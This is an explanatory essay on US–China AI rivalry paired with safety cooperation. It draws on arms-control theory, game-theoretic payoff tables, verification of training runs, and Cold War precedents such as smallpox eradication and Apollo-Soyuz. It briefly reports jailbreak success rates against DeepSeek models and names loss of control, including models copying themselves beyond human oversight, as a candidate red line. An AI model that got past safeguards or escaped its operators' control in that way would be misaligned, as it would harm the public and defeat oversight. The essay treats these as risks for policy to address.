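# Competing on AI capabilities while cooperating on safety with a rival power

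## What does it mean to compete on AI capabilities and cooperate on safety?

Rival states compete on AI capabilities while cooperating on safety when each tries to build and use more powerful AI before the other does, but they still take some joint steps against dangers that neither can manage alone. Most writing on this strategy concerns the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, whose governments have been trying a version of it since September 2026.

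The United States is competing with China on AI capabilities but has agreed to cooperate with it on safety. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes these export controls as an explicit effort to safeguard an American advantage in AI. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists the controls among the pressures still affecting Chinese laboratories in late 2026. In early September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new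 AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). Bessent discussed the channel in a November speech in New York. Each country would use it to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to the summary of the speech in *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The two governments use different names for the talks that go with the channel. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because President Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese State Council announced an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which otherwise match almost phrase for phrase.

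Combining chip controls with an incident channel is less odd than it seems, because the two have different aims. The controls concern which country has the stronger AI, while the channel concerns damage that would hurt both countries or that one might mistake for an attack by the other. It is harder to say whether a government can pursue both aims at once, and the answer depends on some definitions.

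A capability race is competition between states to build and use more powerful AI first. Safety cooperation is any joint or coordinated step rivals take to reduce shared dangers from AI, without agreeing to stop competing. Both mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Many of China's leading models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

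The dangers differ in who, if anyone, intended the harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI as a weapon or a tool of crime, such as designing a pathogen with a model's help. In an accident nobody intends harm, as when an AI agent sent to repair software knocks out a hospital's network. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, bears most directly on loss of control. It helps less with misuse, because the model may be doing exactly what a malicious user intends.

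### Racing, restraint and the mixture

A government could race without cooperating at all, but it would then have no say over harm that starts in the other country. Cooperation has risks too. Bucknall and colleagues set out the ones a state might fear: joint safety work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or let the rival plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system. President Trump has some sympathy with the case for racing. He agreed to the alert system in September 2026 but said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

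An agreement to restrain development itself is at the other end of the range. Both states would pause, slow or cap the training of more powerful models. This would address the danger at its source, but it would also require far more of both sides. A state that held back while its rival cheated could fall behind for good, so each would want proof of what the other was doing. One obvious check is how much computing power a country's developers have used, but Bucknall and colleagues describe the methods for measuring this as nascent. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the US–China dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

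The mixed strategy accepts that the race will continue and tries to make it less dangerous. *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, argues for this strategy on the grounds that a model from either country could cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Its main example is R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Standard jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safety controls, drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, versus 8 percent for comparable American systems. R1-0528 is now an old model, and the numbers will have changed. But the argument still holds, because the United States could lead on every benchmark and still face an attacker who runs a downloaded Chinese model on a rented server.

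Daniel Castro of ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, argues that the United States and China need no shared laws or aligned regulations to do joint research, report incidents to each other and run red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In *New Article with Grace Werner*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that cooperation serves American interests. He argues that no country can have a monopoly on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) and that China will have powerful AI whatever Washington does, so the United States has an interest in how responsibly China builds and uses it.

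### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Figures make Brundage's premise easier to judge. By the most recent count, the lag is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. The first publicly available proprietary model to reach that score was American, and it had done so 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights. Because the lag grows by a day every day until the next strong release, any single figure depends on when it is measured.

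Other measures give a longer lag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed wrote in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

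*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This figure is hard to compare with the other estimates because a percentage on a test does not convert directly into time. On Raschka's index, Kimi scored about 8 percent below the leading American model, which corresponded to a gap of three months.

All of these are averages over many skills, and the gap can be wider in the skills that worry governments most. In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes found Kimi's predecessor, Kimi K3, significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyberattack tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Public releases also don't reveal what laboratories in either country keep to themselves, and Raschka's count leaves out Chinese models whose weights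 are closed. Three to nine months is a fair range for the American lead in late 2026, with the newest measurement at the short end. That lead is worth protecting, but it is much too short for an American government to plan on China having no powerful AI, which is what Brundage's argument requires.

### Parallel promises and joint work

Cooperation can involve very different amounts of contact, and Bucknall and colleagues divide it into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, several parties acknowledge a shared view or agree on a common goal, then pursue it independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed that they meant to guide AI towards good uses, but did not have to do anything together afterwards. In collaboration, the parties pursue the goal together, as the American and British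 AI safety institutes did when they ran a joint testing exercise on AI models.

The distinction between joint work and parallel promises matters more between rivals than between allies like the United States and Britain. Joint work puts people, methods and sometimes equipment within the other side's reach. Parallel promises expose almost nothing, but a government can sign a statement and carry on as before. The incident channel of 2026 is a small piece of collaboration by this definition, since it works only if people at each end send warnings and read the ones they receive.

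American and Chinese scientists have been less cautious about working together than their governments, which have had much less contact with each other. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, although Americans do most of their safety research without foreign co-authors.

Rivals might cooperate on five things:

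- Human control of weapons, so that people and not AI systems take the decision to use nuclear weapons or other military force. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that military AI decisions should involve humans, on Bessent's account in Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
- Accident warnings, through a channel like the one above.
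- Denial of dangerous AI to third parties, chiefly terrorists, criminals and other states that might use a model to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.
- Catastrophic thresholds, or red lines: agreed levels of AI capability or behaviour at which developers must stop or add safeguards. A model that can copy itself beyond human control is a likely candidate, and the Foreign Affairs essay notes that China's AI safety framework of September 2025 already lists that danger.
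- Safety research, from methods for testing models to ways of checking what a developer claims about them.

Promises about weapons and thresholds can start as coordination, with each government binding only itself. Warnings require a working communication channel between the two governments. Research can be either coordinated or joint. Bessent expects the new dialogue to involve comparing notes on how each government tests models, which is far less than testing a model together.

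### Can the two tracks be kept apart?

The mixed strategy assumes that a state can cooperate on safety without weakening its position in the race, and that it can race without wrecking the cooperation. Either assumption could be true while the other is false.

Cooperating on safety while competing on capabilities depends on a technical condition, that the safety knowledge being shared does not also raise capability. Some of it does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Bucknall and colleagues cite this training method as a safety improvement that also improves performance. This is called capability spillover, and a rival who receives the safety method also receives the performance gain. Other safety work seems to avoid this problem. For example, a technique for proving how much computing power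 a training run used does not improve the resulting model. Bucknall and colleagues therefore rate research on verification and shared protocols as easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. The Foreign Affairs essay instead makes a distinction within testing, suggesting that the two countries could discuss how to organise a red team while keeping secret the specific tactics that make a model misbehave.

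There is also a political assumption, that talks on AI can survive disputes over other issues. The first official US–China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, is a discouraging precedent. The essay calls it a failure and blames a mismatch between the American delegation of technical experts and the Chinese delegation of diplomats, who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. It recommends a narrow, stable dialogue insulated from the wider relationship, with help from experts who are close to government but outside it. The arrangements of 2026 developed in nearly the opposite way. They came out of summits that also dealt with tariffs and farm goods, and Bessent, in Newsroom America's summary, described the whole relationship as now defined by the two presidents' dealings with each other. This approach has produced agreements quickly, but it has not yet had to produce or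 sustain one in a year when the presidents were not on speaking terms.

The strategic assumption is that making AI safer does not change the incentive to race. This could be wrong. Suppose a government will accept at most a 2 percent chance of catastrophe from a new military AI system. A careful launch carries a 2 percent risk, and launching six months earlier carries 4 percent, so the government waits. Then joint research with the rival halves both risks. The early launch now carries 2 percent, so the government launches early, and the world faces the same risk as it would have without the research, but six months sooner. Economists call this risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safety measure has made an activity less dangerous. Safety research can also have the opposite effect. A government that hurries because it fears what a careless rival might release has less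 reason to hurry once the rival's systems are safer. Which effect is larger depends on why governments race. Ensuring that the research does not also improve capabilities would not settle the question, because a method that adds nothing to a model's power can still make the early launch look acceptable.

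## Why would adversaries cooperate on weapons and risks at all?

Around 1960, a small group of strategists first worked out the case for cooperating with an enemy over the nuclear missiles both sides were racing to build. They called this arms control, meaning any cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. It doesn't require anyone to give up weapons.

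The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote the best-known text on arms control, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their definition of arms control, reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), starts from the claim that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid an unwanted war, hold down the costs and risks of competing, and limit the violence if war comes anyway. Two governments competing on AI might similarly want to avoid a war that starts because one mistakes the other's runaway AI agent for an attack, to have fewer accidents while they race, and to contain the damage when an accident happens.

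Schelling and Halperin described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. For example, if each side can destroy the other's missiles on the ground, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis and knows that the other does too. A Soviet commander whose missiles would survive an attack could wait. By this logic, the United States was safer if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy, although early writers rarely said so outright. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls that this sounded strange in the late 1950s, when anyone who spoke of common interests with Moscow risked looking soft on Communism and most people thought of disarmament and military policy as opposites.

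The argument depended on a view that strategists had adopted because of nuclear weapons, that armed forces now existed to prevent wars because nobody could win one. It isn't clear that governments see AI this way. When Bessent says that nothing else would matter if China won the AI race, he assumes that the race can have a winner. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the most extreme prize, a "decisive strategic advantage" that would let one country get its way indefinitely. They doubt that AI can deliver it, because the winner would also have to limit the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. But they think a country might consider attacking first merely because it feared that its rival would gain such an advantage. Both governments would still share an interest in avoiding war, but they would have less reason to trust each other to act on it.

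Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in Britain, published *The Control of the Arms Race* in the same year. Krepon (2012), in *Hedley Bull*, quotes his definition of arms control, "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy", which covers the number, type, deployment and use of a state's weapons. Bull expected less of technical arrangements than his American colleagues were reputed to. He thought that arms races grow out of political conflicts and die down with them, and that no technique can insulate a military agreement from politics. This counts against the idea in the *Foreign Affairs* essay that an AI dialogue could be insulated from the wider relationship. On Bull's view, good design might help a US–China channel survive a short period of tension but not a lasting break.

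Governments can also use arms control to compete. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes the pursuit of stability from the pursuit of advantage, in which a government seeks limits that constrain the other side more than itself. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to six tons of large warships for every ten allowed to each of them. An American offer to freeze AI training at today's level would likewise preserve an American lead, as Chinese negotiators would recognize.

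Some shared dangers come from neither rival. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of American and Chinese agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. The common interest is easier to see here than with missiles, because neither government wants the criminals to succeed.

### Two games at once

*The Future of Arms Control*, an article in *Operations Research*, uses game theory to state the classical premise that military preparations, and even war, are nonzero-sum, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Two small tables with invented numbers show what this means for two states racing on AI. In each cell, state A's payoff comes first and state B's second.

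In the capability race, each state either restrains its development or races:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 each.

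In accident prevention, cooperating means warning the other state about one's own AI accidents and treating its warnings as genuine:

| | B cooperates | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A stays silent | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A silent state that hears about its rival's accidents learns something, so it gets 3. It would do better by sending warnings too, because then the rival won't mistake its next accident for an attack. But if the rival stays silent and ignores what it hears, a state that sends warnings only advertises its failures. Each state therefore prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to stay silent otherwise. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that the hunters all want the same outcome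 and can still miss it, because each may suspect that another will leave.

Suppose the two states play both games at once and their payoffs add. If both race and exchange warnings, each gets 1 + 4 = 5. A state that stopped racing would fall to 0 + 4 = 4, and one that stopped sending warnings would fall to 1 + 3 = 4. Neither has any reason to change, so racing while exchanging warnings is rational. But this outcome isn't guaranteed. If both race and stay silent, each gets 3, and a state that began sending warnings alone would drop to 1. To get from 3 to 5, each state needs some assurance that the other will send warnings too.

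This result depends on adding the payoffs from the race and the safety game. Suppose instead that a warning reveals something about the sender's technology and so moves 2 points of advantage in the race from sender to receiver. When both states send warnings, the transfers cancel and each still gets 4 from the safety game. But a state that receives a warning and sends none now gets 5, and a state that sends a warning and receives none gets −2. Each state now does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. The Stag Hunt has become a second Prisoner's Dilemma, although both governments want to prevent accidents just as much as before. Any transfer above 1 point would have the same effect.

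Cooperation on safety can also make racing more attractive by making it less dangerous. Jervis notes that states are more likely to cooperate when mutual defection would hurt them more, and that repeated play gives even states in a Prisoner's Dilemma a reason to hold back. Suppose each state restrains itself as long as the other does, but races permanently once the other has raced. Mutual restraint brings each state 3 a year, while breaking it brings 5 once and then the mutual-racing payoff, P, every year after. If a government values a payoff next year at a fraction w of the same payoff this year, restraint is worthwhile when w is at least 2/(5 − P). With P at 1, as in the table, w must be at least 0.5. If better accident prevention makes a two-sided race less dangerous and raises P to 2, w must be at least 0.67. A government with a w of 0.6 would restrain itself in the first case and race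 in the second.

Vulnerability can also discourage cooperation. Jervis observes that a starving hunter will chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, because one missed meal will kill him. A government that believes a few months' delay in AI could ruin it may likewise refuse a useful exchange of warnings, for fear of misjudging the other side even once.

### Telling defence from offence

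Jervis's article is about the security dilemma, in which the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts. The dilemma nearly disappears when the weapons that protect a country are useless for attacking another. Peaceful states can then recognise each other by the weapons they buy. They also get some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and they can agree to ban them.

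Delegates to the disarmament conferences of the interwar years spent much of their time trying to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that no clean definition exists but thinks rough comparisons are often possible. A fort can't advance into enemy territory. Heavy mobile guns are most useful to the side that has to break through forts. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

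General-purpose AI models are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help an intruder break in, and inspecting the chips or the data centre doesn't reveal which use the operator intends. The operator can also switch between the two uses very quickly, so a rival gets none of the warning time it would have if a neighbour were building tanks.

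Safety measures such as a hotline, or a procedure for shutting down a country's own runaway agents, threaten nobody directly. But Jervis gives examples of defences that made aggression easier. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could no longer march into Germany, and would change their foreign policies. Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences over the battlefield. An AI safety technique could have the same effect if it made a drone swarm obedient enough for generals to use. Warnings about accidents carry less of this risk than research on reliability, because a warning doesn't make the system work better.

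### Who gains more

Even a harmless measure may help one side more than the other. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) made this the centre of a long dispute among scholars of international relations. Grieco argued that because no higher authority protects states, they watch their relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a rival. A state may therefore reject a deal that would benefit it because its partner would benefit more.

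Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discusses the formula that Grieco proposed. In simplified notation it is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner expects 60. With k at 0.7 the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state just about accepts. With k above roughly 0.71 it refuses.

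Lieshout's main objection is that Grieco leaves out what happens without a deal. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains more from the alliance than it does. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that nobody can control. If the danger is large enough, an American government should accept a deal that benefits China more, and vice versa. The argument doesn't apply to milder dangers, where states can tolerate having no deal.

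Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less if their situation wasn't already a Prisoner's Dilemma, and less still as more states compete. The United States and China are close to the two-state case, where relative gains matter most. Accident prevention may be a Stag Hunt, which would help, though the table above shows how easily it could stop being one. When both states send warnings they gain equally, so k has no effect and each still gets 4. A state that stays silent while its rival sends warnings is 3 points ahead, so its payoff becomes 3 + 3k, which is more than 4 once k passes one third. A fairly mild dislike of falling behind would therefore be enough to wreck the exchange. Negotiators could reduce the problem by removing the reward for receiving warnings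 without sending any, for instance by suspending the channel when one side goes quiet.

Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) shifted attention from states' preferences to the constraints they face. On this account, American or Chinese leaders' sensitivity to relative gains (k) depends on whether the rival could later use its gains for coercion, so it isn't a fixed trait. Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated the issue in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco called Powell's model constructive but incomplete, and objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows.

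Powell's approach is the most useful for AI because the constraints may change quickly. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift" problem, in which promises made today have to hold later, when one side is far stronger and has far more to gain by breaking them. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which governments and the people in them change, especially when dominance comes within reach. A rival that expects the leader to pull away by 2028 might therefore worry a good deal about a small gain in 2026 that looks harmless.

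### Inspectors see more than they came for

The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control is that states expect each other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states so often refuse the unrestricted inspections that could prove they aren't cheating. They argue that states refuse because inspectors would also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

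In one model of arms control, one state could secretly arm and the other monitors it. The chance of detecting a violation has to be high enough that the first state expects to lose by cheating, which sets a minimum. But the access that raises this chance also exposes military secrets, and past some maximum the monitor would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Suppose it takes a 60 percent chance of detection to deter cheating, but anything above 40 percent reveals enough to make an attack tempting. Then no level of inspection works, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race. The minimum rises if a state can arm quickly or if the forbidden weapon would greatly change the balance of power. The maximum falls if other secrets are close to what the inspectors need to see.

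If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, some deal would be possible no matter how tempting it was to cheat. And if spies and satellites can catch violations, the two sides don't need inspectors.

Battleships and aircraft between the wars illustrate both halves of the theory. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, and British, American and French officials thought cheating would soon become known. Their naval treaties included no inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Checking for this would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty objected that they would discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down.

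By 1996, Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, so inspections could expose how he was protected. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

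Coe and Vaynman's cases belong to arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Documents from these cases show officials explicitly worrying about the trade-off, which is strong evidence that it mattered. It is harder to establish that the governments would have reached deals without the trade-off, because they also had the motives that Maurer describes.

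### Data centres are not missile silos

*Proving the Negative* (Mark Daley, 2026) applies the theory to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every AI training run above a set amount of computation. Large training runs look about as easy to watch from outside as battleships, because they need thousands of advanced chips, along with power and cooling, in buildings that are hard to hide.

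Inspecting the inside of a data centre, like inspecting an aircraft factory, can reveal sensitive information. The same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking that a training run stayed below the limit might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training work itself. From the answers, it could estimate how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Tests of AI models can also leak secrets. Bucknall and colleagues warn that evaluating a model's knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive national-security information.

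AI capability is also harder to count than missiles, because the same amount of computation yields more capability as algorithms improve. Reasoning models can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more computation while they work on an answer. Developers could split a training run between firms or countries, and they can copy a finished model. Daley points out that if monitors discover a forbidden run only after the model has been copied, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

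Private companies further complicate cooperation. Governments would sign the agreement, but laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would do much of the work to carry it out, and each has its own secrets. Rivals also may not believe that these companies are separate from the state. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military analysts consistently treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as part of American state power. An American president might therefore have trouble convincing Beijing that a dangerous release was a company's decision.

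Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI for analysing the data doesn't solve this, because the same tools that find violations also extract secrets.

Daley proposes designing monitoring to show whether a state is complying while revealing as little else as possible. American officials did something similar for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, devising a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a Soviet factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. In AI, researchers have reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but doing so against a hostile state would be much harder. Time is also short.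 Scientists spent two decades developing and testing verification methods later used in the nuclear test-ban treaty, and over a similar period the AI systems being monitored would change many times.

An agreement to warn about accidents avoids most of these difficulties because it limits nothing. Neither government has to show how much computing power it has used or open a data centre to the other. Either could still hide an accident, but it would gain little in the race and would risk the other side mistaking the damage for an attack. Daley makes a related case for advance notice of large training runs, which he considers weaker than a cap on capabilities but still useful. He adds that such a deal is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give notice.

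## What did the United States and the Soviet Union do together during the Cold War?

While preparing for nuclear war with each other, the United States and the Soviet Union wiped out smallpox and docked two spacecraft in orbit. They also worked to reduce nuclear danger through a hotline, limits on nuclear tests, efforts to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons, and American openness about permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Smallpox and the joint spaceflight are especially relevant to AI because both involved technology with military uses.

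### The campaign against smallpox

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. By 1958 vaccination had largely cleared the disease from Europe and North America, but it was still widespread in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. That May, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, went to Minneapolis for the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), and proposed eradicating smallpox everywhere. His was the first Soviet delegation to attend since the WHO's founding ten years earlier.

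According to the historian Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, Zhdanov made a practical case for eradicating smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936 but still recorded hundreds of imported cases a year, and rich countries had to keep vaccinating people as long as the disease survived anywhere. One global campaign would cost less than vaccinating forever. The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that would keep in hot climates.

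The American delegation showed little interest. Washington was already paying for much of a WHO malaria campaign in which the Soviets had no role, and it saw no reason to help Moscow take the lead. The assembly adopted smallpox eradication as a goal but provided almost no money. For several years the programme had a budget of $100,000 to $200,000, one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff.

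By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in developing countries. President Johnson wanted a cheap, uncontroversial way to show that the United States cooperated with others, and in May he promised to help eradicate smallpox within ten years. At home, officials defended such health programmes in Cold War terms, with one arguing that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty". The promise came without a guaranteed budget. When the WHO's director-general asked for $2.4 million for smallpox the next year, the United States tried to cap the organisation's overall budget at a lower level, but developing countries outvoted it.

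The intensified campaign against smallpox began in 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist whose salary the US government continued to pay. Soviet officials complained at first that a Soviet idea should have a Soviet director. Then Dmitry Venediktov, who headed the Soviet delegation, told Henderson that they had checked him out and would support him. When some Soviet vaccine was found to be poor, Henderson raised the problem privately and helped set up quality controls, sparing Moscow public embarrassment. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of field specimens. The teams also switched from trying to vaccinate everybody to finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people living around them.

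The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses for the smallpox eradication programme. Manela puts the programme's total cost at $98 million, of which the United States paid $25 million directly and more through the WHO. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts American spending at $32 million, about two years of what the country had been spending on smallpox control at home. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and an international commission certified eradication in December 1979.

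Henderson later recalled only one political quarrel, when a Soviet colleague refused to let the final report quote the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela finds from the archives that the relationship was more fragile, but has no doubt that the programme needed both American money and Soviet vaccine.

### A weapon made from the same virus

While the Soviet Union was donating vaccine, it was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. In 1992 a senior official from its biological warfare programme revealed that it had produced a highly lethal strain and stored a large amount of the virus, according to the history website Not Even Past. The Soviet Union was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans this work but provided for no routine inspections. It was violating the treaty during the last two years of the eradication campaign, while still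 helping to eradicate the disease.

The campaign succeeded anyway because it didn't depend on Soviet honesty about weapons. Field teams could count cases and laboratories could test vaccine. On those matters the Soviet Union was a good partner, and Henderson had sound reasons to trust the officials he dealt with. But their reliability didn't show anything about the weapons programme, which another part of the Soviet state ran. American intelligence would have been seriously mistaken to treat a decade of successful health work as a sign that Moscow was keeping the weapons treaty.

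Eradication also made smallpox a more dangerous weapon. Once the disease was gone, countries could stop vaccinating, which accounted for much of the saving, but children born afterwards had no immunity. A government that had kept the virus would have had a more effective weapon in 1985 than in 1965, partly because of its own donations. This was a problem whether or not Soviet leaders had planned it.

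A similar problem could arise with AI. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a standard method for stopping runaway AI agents, and hospitals and power companies then dropped their older protections. A state that had secretly learned to defeat the method would gain from everyone else's reliance on it.

### A docking ring with no junior partner

In October 1970, NASA engineers flew to Moscow to discuss making American and Soviet spacecraft compatible. The practical purpose was rescue, since one country could hardly save the other's stranded crew if their craft couldn't dock. American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers had warned the engineers that the Soviets would talk at length and then "break our hearts", according to Apollo Explorer's online copy of *The Partnership*, NASA's official history.

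Existing docking systems had a probe on one craft that entered a cone on the other. The Americans first suggested putting an Apollo-type cone in the Soviet ship. *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* (Jenks, 2021), which draws on Soviet archives and memoirs, explains that the Soviets rejected this because they were unwilling to be the passive partner. They had also turned down a link-up with Skylab, the planned American space station, partly because they would have had to reveal sensitive details of their systems and might not have received as much in return. Engineers in both countries, however, had already been thinking about a system with two matching halves.

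In the matching system, each ship had a ring with guide fingers around it. As the ships met, the fingers of one ring slid between those of the other until latches caught. Either ship could take the active role, in which its ring absorbed the shock and drew the two together before a set of hooks locked them.

The engineers settled most of the basic docking design in Moscow in late 1971, in meetings that the official history on Apollo Explorer describes in detail. They started from the Soviet design, which had three guide fingers instead of the American four, and added American capture latches. Each side could build its own type of shock absorber, electromechanical for the Soviets and hydraulic for the Americans, as long as both types could absorb the force of docking. Caldwell Johnson, the chief American designer in the talks, agreed to three fingers because NASA had invested little in its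 own version, though some colleagues in Houston accused him of caving in.

President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, signed a space agreement on 24 May 1972 that included a joint flight in 1975. Two days later, the same Moscow summit produced the first nuclear weapons agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). NASA's historians, on Apollo Explorer, thought the space project's fixed date made it harder for either government to stall.

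### Keeping secrets on each side of the ring

The design of the Apollo-Soyuz mission limited what the two countries had to show each other. NASA's *Apollo Soyuz Test Project* explains that each country built its own docking system to agreed specifications. Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen, while the air in Soyuz was closer to the air on Earth. NASA built an airlock to connect them, so neither country had to redesign its cabin. The Soviet space industry was part of a secret military complex, so the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which had no role in developing spacecraft, dealt with NASA on its behalf. The Soviets also built a new test site away from their secret ones.

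Some Americans still called the project a giveaway. The NASA officials who ran it replied that Apollo equipment was already out of date. They had lent the Soviets a radio transceiver, for example, but NASA was replacing that model, and the Soviets couldn't have copied it without factories able to make the parts. Chris Kraft, who directed NASA's space centre in Houston, thought the Soviets could have learned most from how NASA managed large programmes, but he doubted they could apply it. He added that NASA had learned a good deal about the Soviet programme in return. These officials were defending their own project to NASA's historians, but their point about old equipment is persuasive because Apollo never flew again.

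Suspicion continued up to the launch. A congressional committee asked the CIA how far Soyuz flights served intelligence and military purposes. The Soviets also had a second crew aboard their Salyut space station, and a CIA official doubted that their controllers could manage two missions safely. Senator William Proxmire urged NASA to wait until the Salyut crew had landed, but NASA refused, according to Time's *Appointment in Space*.

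The American Apollo and Soviet Soyuz spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975. According to NASA, they stayed together for nearly two days, and the crews carried out five joint experiments. National pride affected even the crews' handshake. The Americans were supposed to enter Soyuz, but they hung back at the hatch and invited the Soviets into the module between the ships. Jenks concludes from a grainy photograph that the cosmonaut Aleksei Leonov reached through the opening and the astronaut Thomas Stafford took his hand there. The Soviets later said that the handshake had happened inside Soyuz.

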